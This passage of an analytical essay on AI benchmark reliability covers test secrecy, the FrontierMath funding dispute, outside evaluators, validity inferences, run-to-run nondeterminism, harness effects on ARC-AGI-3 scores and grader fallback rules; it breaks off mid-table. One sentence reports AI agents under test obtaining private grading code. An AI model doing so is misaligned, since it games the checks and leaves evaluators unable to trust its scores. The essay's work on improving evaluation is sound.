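Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They warn that AI tests need tighter secrecy than the SAT, because a commercial provider receives the full text of every item, while a student remembers only a little of an exam.

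The argument for secrecy comes partly from economic models of incentives. A developer who knows exactly what earns points can put all its effort into that. In one of these models, the evaluator announces two possible ways of weighting the score and later picks one at random. If the invoice company said that either tax calculations or foreign currencies would count most, M's developer would have reason to work on both. The result assumes that the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. In other models, openness works better, especially when developers respond to a known target by making real improvements.

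The map helps less with the grader. Truong and colleagues class the matching rule as content, which they would hide, but they include scoring criteria in the design, which they would publish. The invoice company's comparison script contains no answers, so the company could publish it and keep the invoices sealed. Outsiders could then discover that the script rejects "1,242" without learning anything about the items.

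### The items, the grader and the keeper

The main objection to sealed tests is that outsiders cannot check any of these three. Readers can see that the medical question in *Know2Guess* is missing its list of options because Meng and colleagues published it. In a sealed test, the same fault could go unnoticed and lower scores for years. Kaggle's leaks also support the objection, since competitors could find the revealing timestamps only because they had the files. Sculley and colleagues count having many people look for faults among the strengths of competitions, and a test that one organisation keeps and runs in private lacks this.

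The keeper may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI both ranks models and supplies developers with training data. Truong and colleagues worry that the training data and the test could share patterns, which would favour Scale's clients even if nobody intended it.

In January 2025 a dispute arose over FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the test, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged that the contract had ruled out earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems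 and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check results independently.

The dispute produced no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and o3's score may have been entirely fair. But the developer with the record score had access to most of a test that was closed to the public, and readers in December had no way of knowing that. Even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust its settings. Epoch's separate set was the right kind of remedy, although outsiders had to take Epoch's word that OpenAI had not seen it.

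An independent inspector could help settle such doubts, but would need to publish something others can check. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, these evaluators would have access to internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of this access useful, and its title sums up the difficulty. An inspector who has read the sealed invoices, the grader and the logs may have excellent reasons to believe the 97 per cent, but without published evidence everyone else has only the inspector's word.

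The terms of access therefore matter a great deal. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, refuse payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and what kind of access they have.

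Evaluators can still face pressure under rules like these. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's separate standard for independence because its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot address an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will mean no further invitations. That fear is hard to remove while developers choose whom to invite.

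Laboratories' practice also falls short of their promises. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them less than the employee-level access that the company's chief executive had pledged. The security researcher Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that outsiders could not discover or verify several recent incidents until the laboratories disclosed them. Secrecy can also fail. In July 2026, AI agents under test obtained private grading code.

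### Releasing the test afterwards

Many of these objections concern permanent secrecy. The evaluator needs to hide the items from the models only until the test is over, and can then publish everything. Cruz and Aji base their Olympiad on this idea. Publication restores many, though not all, of the checks.

| What an outsider wants to check | Can they check it after release? |
|---|---|
| Are the items and the answer key correct? | Yes, by reading them |
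| Did the organisers change the items after sealing them? | Yes, if they published a hash beforehand |
| Did the grader reject correct answers? | Only in part without the raw outputs, because outsiders can test the code but cannot re-score the run |
| Does the score hold up in a second run? | Yes for a model with public weights; for a commercial model, only while the provider still offers the same version |
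| Were similar items already online before the test? | In part, since outsiders can search the web but usually not the training data |
| Did the provider secretly use another model or extra tools? | No |
| Did an organiser tip off an entrant? | No, unless someone left a trace or talks |

In the Olympiad plan, Cruz and Aji allow the organisers to withhold commercial models' raw outputs and release only summary figures, such as the number of errors and timeouts. This is a weakness, because someone who later found six wrong totals in the invoice key could correct the key but not M's score. Once the items are public, the organisers have little reason to withhold M's answers, so it would be better to make releasing them a condition of entry.

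Hidden help is harder to deal with because a commercial provider answers the organisers' requests on its own servers, where it could pass difficult items to a stronger model. Cruz and Aji suggest including some items twice to reveal unstable behaviour, but this would not catch a provider that consistently sent the same items to the stronger model. They accept that a provider's promise to keep one version fixed is not a technical guarantee, and they would rank commercial models separately from models that the organisers run themselves.

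Releasing a test also means that the organisers need new items for every round, because a new model's score on last year's exam is open to the same doubt as a score on any public test. Two hundred new invoices are easy to produce, but hundreds of original research-level mathematics problems are not, so the keeper of a test like FrontierMath has a strong reason to keep them sealed. The keeper could release a sample each year, and outsiders could judge the quality of the sealed items from it if the keeper chose it at random.

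If a customer buys M in November because of its score on a sealed test, an error found in the answer key in January comes too late for that decision. For subjects such as biological weapons, the answers can never be released, so outsiders will always have to rely on the people who keep them.

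## The case that no fixed test supports a claim of general reliability

Suppose the company has satisfied both camps. M had no access to the 200 invoices before the test, the company has since published everything, and three outside teams have re-run the test and got 194 each time. A customer now wants to enter M's totals into its accounts without anyone checking them. The third group thinks the 97 per cent doesn't justify this, however often others reproduce it.

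*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies validity theory, which psychologists and educational researchers developed for exams and personality tests, to machine learning. It adapts the version associated with Michael Kane, in which a test is not valid or invalid in itself, and anyone who draws a conclusion from a score must defend every inference leading to it. The paper compares these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

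### From 194 correct answers to a customer's accounts

The customer's reasoning has four steps, and each needs its own assumption.

| Step | The conclusion about M | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| From outputs to a score | M answered 194 of the 200 items correctly | The key and the grader are right, and the outputs came from M under the published protocol |
| From the score to similar items | M would get about 97 per cent of further invoices like these right | M was not trained or tuned on the items, and they are a large enough random draw from all such invoices |
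| From similar items to a named ability | M can read invoices | The items cover what people mean by reading invoices, and M could not have scored well in some other way |
| From the ability to behaviour in use | M's totals can go into the accounts | M is consistent from one attempt to the next, and the customer's software, invoices and staff don't introduce errors that the test missed |

Perfect agreement among the three outside teams and a careful check of the answer key and grader together establish only the claim in the top row of the table. A replication on new items would also test the claim in the second row, but only for invoices written to the same specification.

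Even that modest extension can go wrong. Researchers collected new images for ImageNet by following the original procedure. The ranking of the models held, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models did 11 to 14 per cent worse. The drop was smaller for newer models, which would be unexpected if years of reuse had inflated the scores, so the researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. If a matching sample is this hard to draw on purpose, a customer with handwritten invoices in another language has little reason to expect 97 per cent.

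Inferring a named ability from the test results raises a different problem. M's answers fit the description "can read invoices", but they fit "can add up short, typed invoices with a single tax rate" just as well. Both descriptions predict success on every item in the test, but only the first predicts success on an invoice with two tax rates and a credit note. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The emeralds examined so far cannot show which description will hold for an emerald first examined after that date. Similarly, two thousand more invoices of the same kind wouldn't help the company choose between the two descriptions of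 M, because both predict success on all of them.

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Exams written for people often have problems with construct validity when AI systems take them. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the complaint that professional exams "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at", which would make a pass weak evidence of medical or legal skill.

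Reynolds supports the last step with a real case. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools retrieve text from trusted databases. A preregistered evaluation later found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries. The vendors had inferred the behaviour of the whole product from a property of one component, without observing the product.

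Reynolds's main point is that combining the results of two sound studies can give a wrong answer. Suppose one study finds that M gets 3 per cent of a customer's totals wrong, and another finds that the customer's accountants catch 90 per cent of the wrong totals produced by a range of models. Multiplying the 3 per cent by the 10 per cent that the accountants miss suggests that 0.3 per cent of totals will be wrong after checking. But M's mistakes may be more plausible than those of weaker models. If the accountants catch only half of them, the true figure is 1.5 per cent, five times the estimate.

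### Tests of everything

The argument in its current form goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title alludes to a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. The rooms are arbitrary (there is a Carrot Room), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that tests of "general" vision or language understanding are similarly arbitrary and incomplete.

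One of their two main cases is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of language tasks. Its designers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30 proposals and narrowed them to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. They did not first work out which skills make up language understanding and then choose tasks to cover them. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on the successor test, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

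The finite size of such tests is part of Raji and colleagues' objection, but it can't be the whole problem, because a poll of 1,000 voters can support a claim about millions. Pollsters know who the voters are and can sample them at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding, so nobody can draw a random sample of them, and a test with ten times as many tasks would have the same problem. Raji and colleagues make this point when they write that adding rooms would not fix the museum. By contrast, someone could draw a random sample from all the invoices a particular firm received in October.

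### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers justify drawing conclusions about abilities from test items. The review started with 46,114 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522, which 29 experts checked by hand. The experts kept 445, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and what its authors claimed.

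Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what their tests were meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". The test items came entirely from easily obtained material in 12.3 per cent of cases, and partly in another 27.0 per cent. Bean and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would cope with larger numbers.

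Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

A test can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is, so these figures show how often the justification is missing, not how often the conclusion is false. They are also approximate. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The sample leaves out tests that AI companies released without peer review.

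Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks measure what their labels say. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If the labels are accurate, two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those from a test of reasoning.

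Many safety benchmarks failed this check. Among those labelled as tests of bias, refusal or unsafe-content detection, the correlations between model rankings were often near or below zero. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning, however, ranked the models so similarly that the results did not justify treating the two as separate abilities.

The clearest case is BBQ, which developers often report as their only measure of bias. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests.

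Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If it does, a good score on one of these tests would give little support to the claim that a model is unbiased.

### Failure rates as a lower bound

Claims about safety depend most on the final step, inferring how a system will behave in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against the standards of safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of a failure with its severity. They found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks covered only known, predefined risks, and 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which give a rude reply and a dangerous one the same weight. In 68 per cent, the model answered only a single message. They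 ask readers to treat these counts as indications of a trend.

Developers acknowledged uncertainty for 94 per cent of the benchmarks, but usually in a disclaimer. Those who addressed it mostly checked whether their graders agreed with each other, and a few repeated their runs or reported error margins. Developers discussed how far test results carry over to deployment only in statements about the test's scope.

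Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety margins of engineers, who design a bridge to carry more than the load they expect. An evaluator would treat the failure rate on the benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and add a margin for whatever the test left out. If M gets 3 per cent of the test invoices wrong, the customer should plan for at least 3 per cent in use. (With only 200 items, the 3 per cent is itself uncertain.)

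This is a prudent habit for a customer, but it won't always be right. If the company had filled its test with unusually difficult invoices, M would probably make fewer mistakes in use than on the test. Safety tests are often unusually difficult because they consist of requests that most users never make.

Another of Yu and colleagues' recommendations shows how large the effect can be. The model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of test requests for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up 0.14 per cent of queries in a collection of real conversations, so Yu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get about 7 failures per 100,000 queries. (This row of their table follows from that formula, but two of the other three don't.) The 4.9 per cent may be a reasonable lower bound on the failure rate for hateful requests, but it would be about 700 times too high as a lower bound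 for everything users ask.

The proposal also leaves the size of the margin to expert judgement and each field's tolerance for risk, so two careful evaluators could reach very different conclusions from the same test result about whether a system is safe enough.

### The defence of narrow claims

Defenders of bounded tests can accept nearly all of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka attribute the limits of benchmarking to the inferences people draw, and they recommend narrowing a conclusion until the evidence supports it. "M got 194 of these 200 right" is a narrow claim, but it is true and anyone can check it. It is also useful, because if M had got only 110 right, the customer could have ruled it out without further testing.

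Bean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

Another claim narrower than general reliability is that one model ranks above another. When researchers built an image collection to be as unlike ImageNet as possible and trained the best-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy figures generally don't carry over between datasets. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a piece from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on a book by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, therefore describes rankings as the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. A stable ranking would help a customer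 choose between M and a competitor, but not decide whether to stop checking the totals. Rankings also can't be assumed to be stable outside image recognition, since Desai and colleagues' safety benchmarks often ranked models differently.

A narrow claim can be enough to decide whether to use a tool. Reynolds gives an example, with invented numbers, of a law firm that wants an AI tool to draft research memos for its lawyers to review. The firm decides in advance to accept the tool for a type of request only if it can be confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the reviewed memos contain a serious defect. It tests 200 past requests of each of two types. The tool passes on termination clauses, where 1 reviewed memo in 200 is defective, but fails on notice periods, where 18 are. The firm can use the tool for termination clauses without settling whether the model is capable of legal reasoning.

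The invoice customer could do the same with 200 invoices drawn at random from its own files, counting the wrong totals that remain after its accountants' checks. This small, fixed test would support a claim of reliability for this firm, this version of M and this way of working. The argument against fixed tests is therefore much stronger when the claim is general than when it is local.

Defenders also reply that the alternatives are harder to refute. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) advocates giving an AI agent a long, messy real-world task and studying closely what it does. In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where certain credentials were stored. This is good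 evidence that an agent can handle the whole process, including Apple's forms and review, which ordinary coding tests leave out.

This kind of evaluation is poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations often consist of a single run, that others cannot cleanly reproduce them, and that human help makes it hard to tell the agent's work from the evaluators'. If the agent had got stuck, the evaluators could have decided that the obstacle was incidental and helped it past. They would have no such discretion on the invoice test, which has a pass mark of 190.

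### Where the two sides agree

Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they ask for tests of concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context. Kapoor and colleagues want their evaluations to complement benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka think broader conclusions need more evidence. They could all accept that M got 194 of these 200 invoices right, but none would infer from this alone that M is reliable with invoices.

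Freiesleben and Zezulka disagree more with Raji and colleagues about whether many narrow results can add up to a general one. Freiesleben and Zezulka think researchers can investigate this by trying other tests and seeing which results carry over. Raji and colleagues expect little from more tests when nobody has defined what the collection is supposed to represent. The more hopeful view is probably right for invoices, because an accountant could list the main kinds and the company could sample each. Nobody has yet drawn up such a list for "general reasoning".

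## Whether a run can be repeated

Someone who re-runs the invoice test may well get a result other than 194. The company might then suspect the outsider of a mistake, and the outsider might suspect the company of reporting its luckiest run, even if both followed the protocol exactly. To judge whether the difference is suspicious, they need to know what can change between two runs and by how much.

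### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Random sampling is the obvious cause of differences between runs. Suppose that on item 17 M assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the correct total, 1242, and 10 per cent to 1035, the total before tax. At a temperature of 1, the software picks 1035 about one time in ten. An evaluator who runs the model's software can repeat these choices by setting a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws.

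At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be identical every time. In practice it often isn't, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again.
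- If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers affects the sum. Each rounding error is small because computers keep many digits, but a language model adds a very large number of terms for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why the grouping changes between runs. A server collects requests from several users and processes them as a batch. A large batch keeps every core of the graphics processor busy, so each core can compute its own sums from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The probabilities M computes for item 17 therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are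 using the server. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable, and every later token depends on that choice.

The calculations that produce a model's answer don't normally depend on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first, though engineers often blamed that unpredictable order when repeated runs gave different results. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gives exactly the same result each time.

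To measure the effect, the Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

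The Lab's solution is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is hardest in attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, because computing each sum on a single core is too slow for a long text, so the sum has to be split into pieces. The Lab fixed the size of the pieces rather than their number, so a sum over 1,000 entries is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new routines, all 1,000 responses were identical.

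The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The improved version's extra 60 per cent of running time hardly matters for a test of 200 invoices. The Lab had put little effort into speed, and others have since built on its work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

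An evaluator can use the fix only on a server they control, so it doesn't help with a commercial model unless the provider installs it. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the sums. A seed doesn't solve the problem at higher temperatures either. If rounding moves the probability of "1242" from 0.9000 to 0.8999, the same random draw selects a different token when it falls between those two values.

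Eighty different responses can still receive the same score. Queens is in New York City, so a grader checking Feynman's birthplace should accept either answer. Short answers such as invoice totals will probably change less often than long chains of reasoning, where one different token can lead to a different method.

### When the model or its surroundings change

Rounding usually causes small differences, but a provider can replace the model altogether. Many providers offer a model under an alias, a general name that they can point to a newer version without notice. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) note in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that results reported for "gpt-4o" in two papers written months apart may come from different models. They therefore want evaluators to report the date of each run, which readers can compare with the provider's record of changes,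 if it publishes one.

Even a minor update to a model can change its score. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 72.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, and a version called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at 78.1 per cent in October.

If a paper names the dated snapshot it tested, outsiders know which version to re-run, but they can do so only until the provider withdraws it. When a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who has kept a copy can still run it.

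An agent's results depend on the outside services it uses as well as on the model. Suppose the company extends its test to foreign invoices and lets M look up exchange rates on a bank's website. By December the rates have moved, so the answer key from September is wrong. The bank may also have redesigned its site or begun to block automated visitors. M could then fail items it used to pass, even though M itself hasn't changed. The iPhone app trial by Kapoor and colleagues had the same weakness, because Apple can change its forms and review rules at any time.

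Evaluators can keep an environment's software unchanged by using a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries and system files it needs. The stored package is called an image, and anyone who downloads it by its digest, a hash of the contents, gets the same files. A tag such as "latest" is a label that the publisher can later move to a different image. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give the example of OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. Its instructions did not include a digest, so someone who follows them a year later may download a different environment.

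Publishing a container image is more exact than publishing the recipe for building it. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, gives the command for building its environment, but the image's digest (a hash of its contents) differs from one build to the next. Sometimes only a timestamp has changed, but rebuilding can also install a newer version of a library.

A container can include a copy of a website, which would keep the bank's exchange rates the same in every run and the answer key correct. But the test would no longer show whether M can use the live site. A container also cannot include a commercial model that runs on its provider's servers.

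### The same model with a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how efficiently a system solves them compared with people. Changing the harness has affected scores more than many new models do.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI wrote its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

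ARC Prize now runs two harnesses. In the standard one, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the provider's features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both for a model from September, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figures for its successor in November.

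| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, OpenAI's own adaptation) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (best result at any reasoning effort) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A re-run of GPT-6.2 Astra with the wrong harness would miss the published score by about 30 points. Reasoning effort also matters, at least with the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level.

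OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that customers get in its products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The two positions answer different questions. A customer who will use the model with those features should look at the adapted score, and someone who wants to compare models under identical conditions should look at the standard one. (Identical conditions can still suit some models better than others, as GPT-5.6 Sol's lost reasoning showed.)

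Comparisons can mislead when they mix scores from the official harness and the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize's results page also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in the same column, although the lower score comes from the official harness and the higher one from the adapter. With the official harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6.

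The adapter also makes a run harder to check, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the provider's system carries from one move to the next. The log therefore lacks part of what led to each move. With the standard harness, everything the model carries forward is in its visible notes.

A report should specify prompts as precisely as harnesses. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade a university exam with and without a short "strict grader" preamble. With the preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models became far too inaccurate to use, and some gave nearly every student zero. Two sentences about withholding credit caused most of the loss in accuracy, while replacing the word "harsh" with "fair" made little difference. Nobody could repeat the run from a report that described the prompt only as "we told the model to grade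 strictly."

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores, about ten points apart, for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They spent an afternoon on the reports and still couldn't decide which to cite. One score came from the official agent harness and the other from a custom one, and the developers of the official harness had since moved its version label.

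They then examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, along with their code repositories. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are static sets of questions or short programming problems. One auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields: the version of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the digest of a container image or reported what it cost to run the models.

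Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures show that the harness field, which doesn't apply to static tests, raised the agent papers' average, although they suggest the field lowered it. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field and would have averaged 0.36 overall without it. Some of the gap between the agent and static papers may come from uneven marking of the cost field. The MBPP paper received full marks for reporting the computing power used in training, while the SWE-bench paper received zero although it also reported training time. But even if MBPP had received zero on that field, the static papers would still have averaged 0.59.

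The averages are rough because the auditor made a single pass, nobody else scored the papers independently, and only the abstract and repository were available for two of the agent benchmarks. The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well later evaluators document their runs. The finding that there were no container digests is more reliable, because checking for one takes little judgement.

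Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend better software over stricter peer review. For two agent harnesses, they wrote additions of about 30 lines that save the settings to a file after every run. A leaderboard could require this file with each submission.

### What the international network asks of evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 best-practice document that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. It asks evaluators to run several trials per item, choose the number with their budget in mind, and record that number.

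The network also wants evaluators to name the company that served the model, because providers can offer the same model with different input length limits or with the weights stored at lower precision. Evaluators should report the reasoning effort and give the evaluation a version number that separates design changes from small corrections. They should also label each log as debugging, development or final test, and record the settings they tried and dropped. These records would help reveal whether a company had tried thirty prompts on the invoice test.

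Some of this advice is harder to follow with a small test. The network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 per cent of the items to tune the prompt and settings, which would leave the invoice company only 40 to 60 of its 200 items for the final score. A company that tunes very little could reserve more for scoring.

The network's check for faulty serving also seems too weak. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, using an exploratory set that might contain two to five items. If a fault had cut M's accuracy from 97 to 90 per cent, M would still get five out of five right about 59 per cent of the time. A larger comparison would catch more faults, but it could introduce a bias if evaluators looked for errors only when their score was below the developer's.

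The document covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents, which are harder to test repeatably. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, including how close two runs must be to count as agreeing.

### What counts as agreement

The company can answer that question for its own test by stating a tolerance before anyone repeats the run. To choose one, it needs to know how much M's score varies between runs. Suppose repeated runs show that M always gets 188 of the invoices right, always gets two wrong, and gets each of the other ten right 60 per cent of the time, for an average score of 194. If the ten vary independently, two honestly reported runs of the same setup will differ by five or more items only about 4 per cent of the time, so a tolerance of four items is reasonable. A re-run that scored 191 would agree with the original, but if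 it scored 188, both sides should look for a changed model, a missing setting or a selected result.

Running the test more times allows a stricter comparison. If both sides ran it five times and compared their averages, a tolerance of two items would carry a similar risk of a false alarm to a wider tolerance on single runs. They should also compare the results item by item, because two runs could both score 194 and fail different invoices. The same tolerance would be too narrow for a replication on new invoices.

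*RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, also accepts results within a set range, so one run without a fixed seed can count as a successful reproduction. An agent gets no credit for reporting that it can't obtain the necessary weights or data. That may be sensible for grading agents, but a customer who can't re-run M because its provider has withdrawn it has learned nothing about whether the 97 per cent was right.

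Once the provider withdraws the snapshot, the frozen outputs are the main record left, and outsiders can no longer confirm that M produced them. An independent re-run is therefore best done before then. If M used outside tools, the record should include what those tools returned. Without the exchange rate that M received from the bank's website in September, nobody could later tell whether M had made a mistake or had correctly used a rate that has since changed.

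## Whether the grader is right, and what re-scoring stored outputs reveals

If two scripts give different scores to the same 200 stored responses, the difference comes from the grading, not from M, the prompt or rounding on a server.

### Parsers and fallbacks

A script that grades short answers usually has a parser and a fallback. The parser looks for an answer in an expected form, such as an option letter or a number after the word "Total". The fallback is the rule that applies when the parser finds nothing. Suppose M writes "The amount payable is 1,242.00" and the invoice script's parser finds no "Total". One fallback would mark the item wrong. Another would take the last number in the response, which works here but would return 9 if M had added "for chairs, quantity 9". A reader who sees only the 97 per cent can't tell which fallback the company chose.

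Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured the effect of such choices on multiple-choice tests about images. In MMAD, a test of industrial inspection, one item shows a part and asks whether it is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". A model replied, "The object is a nail." This doesn't answer the question, but MMAD's published script counts it as "Yes", the correct answer.

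The script's fallback compares the characters in the response with those in each option and picks the closest option. MMAD's script sets the minimum similarity to zero, so any response matches some option. The reply about the nail contains an "e" followed later by an "s", as "Yes" does, but no "n" followed later by an "o".

Hasan and Lwowski read the official scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks. When a model's answer is unreadable, three of the scripts pick the closest option, as MMAD's does, two pick an option at random, and one always assumes "yes". MathVista's script also picks the closest option, but only after a language model has tried to extract the answer. MathVision's script abstains, which means it marks the answer wrong. None of the papers that introduced these benchmarks reports how much of a model's score comes from the fallback.

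### Two scores for the same outputs

To measure this, Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models that each fit on a single 16 GB graphics card. They used temperature zero, stored every response and then changed only the fallback. The results for MMAD's 1,670 items were:

| Model | Responses the parser could not read | Score with the closest-option fallback | Score with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
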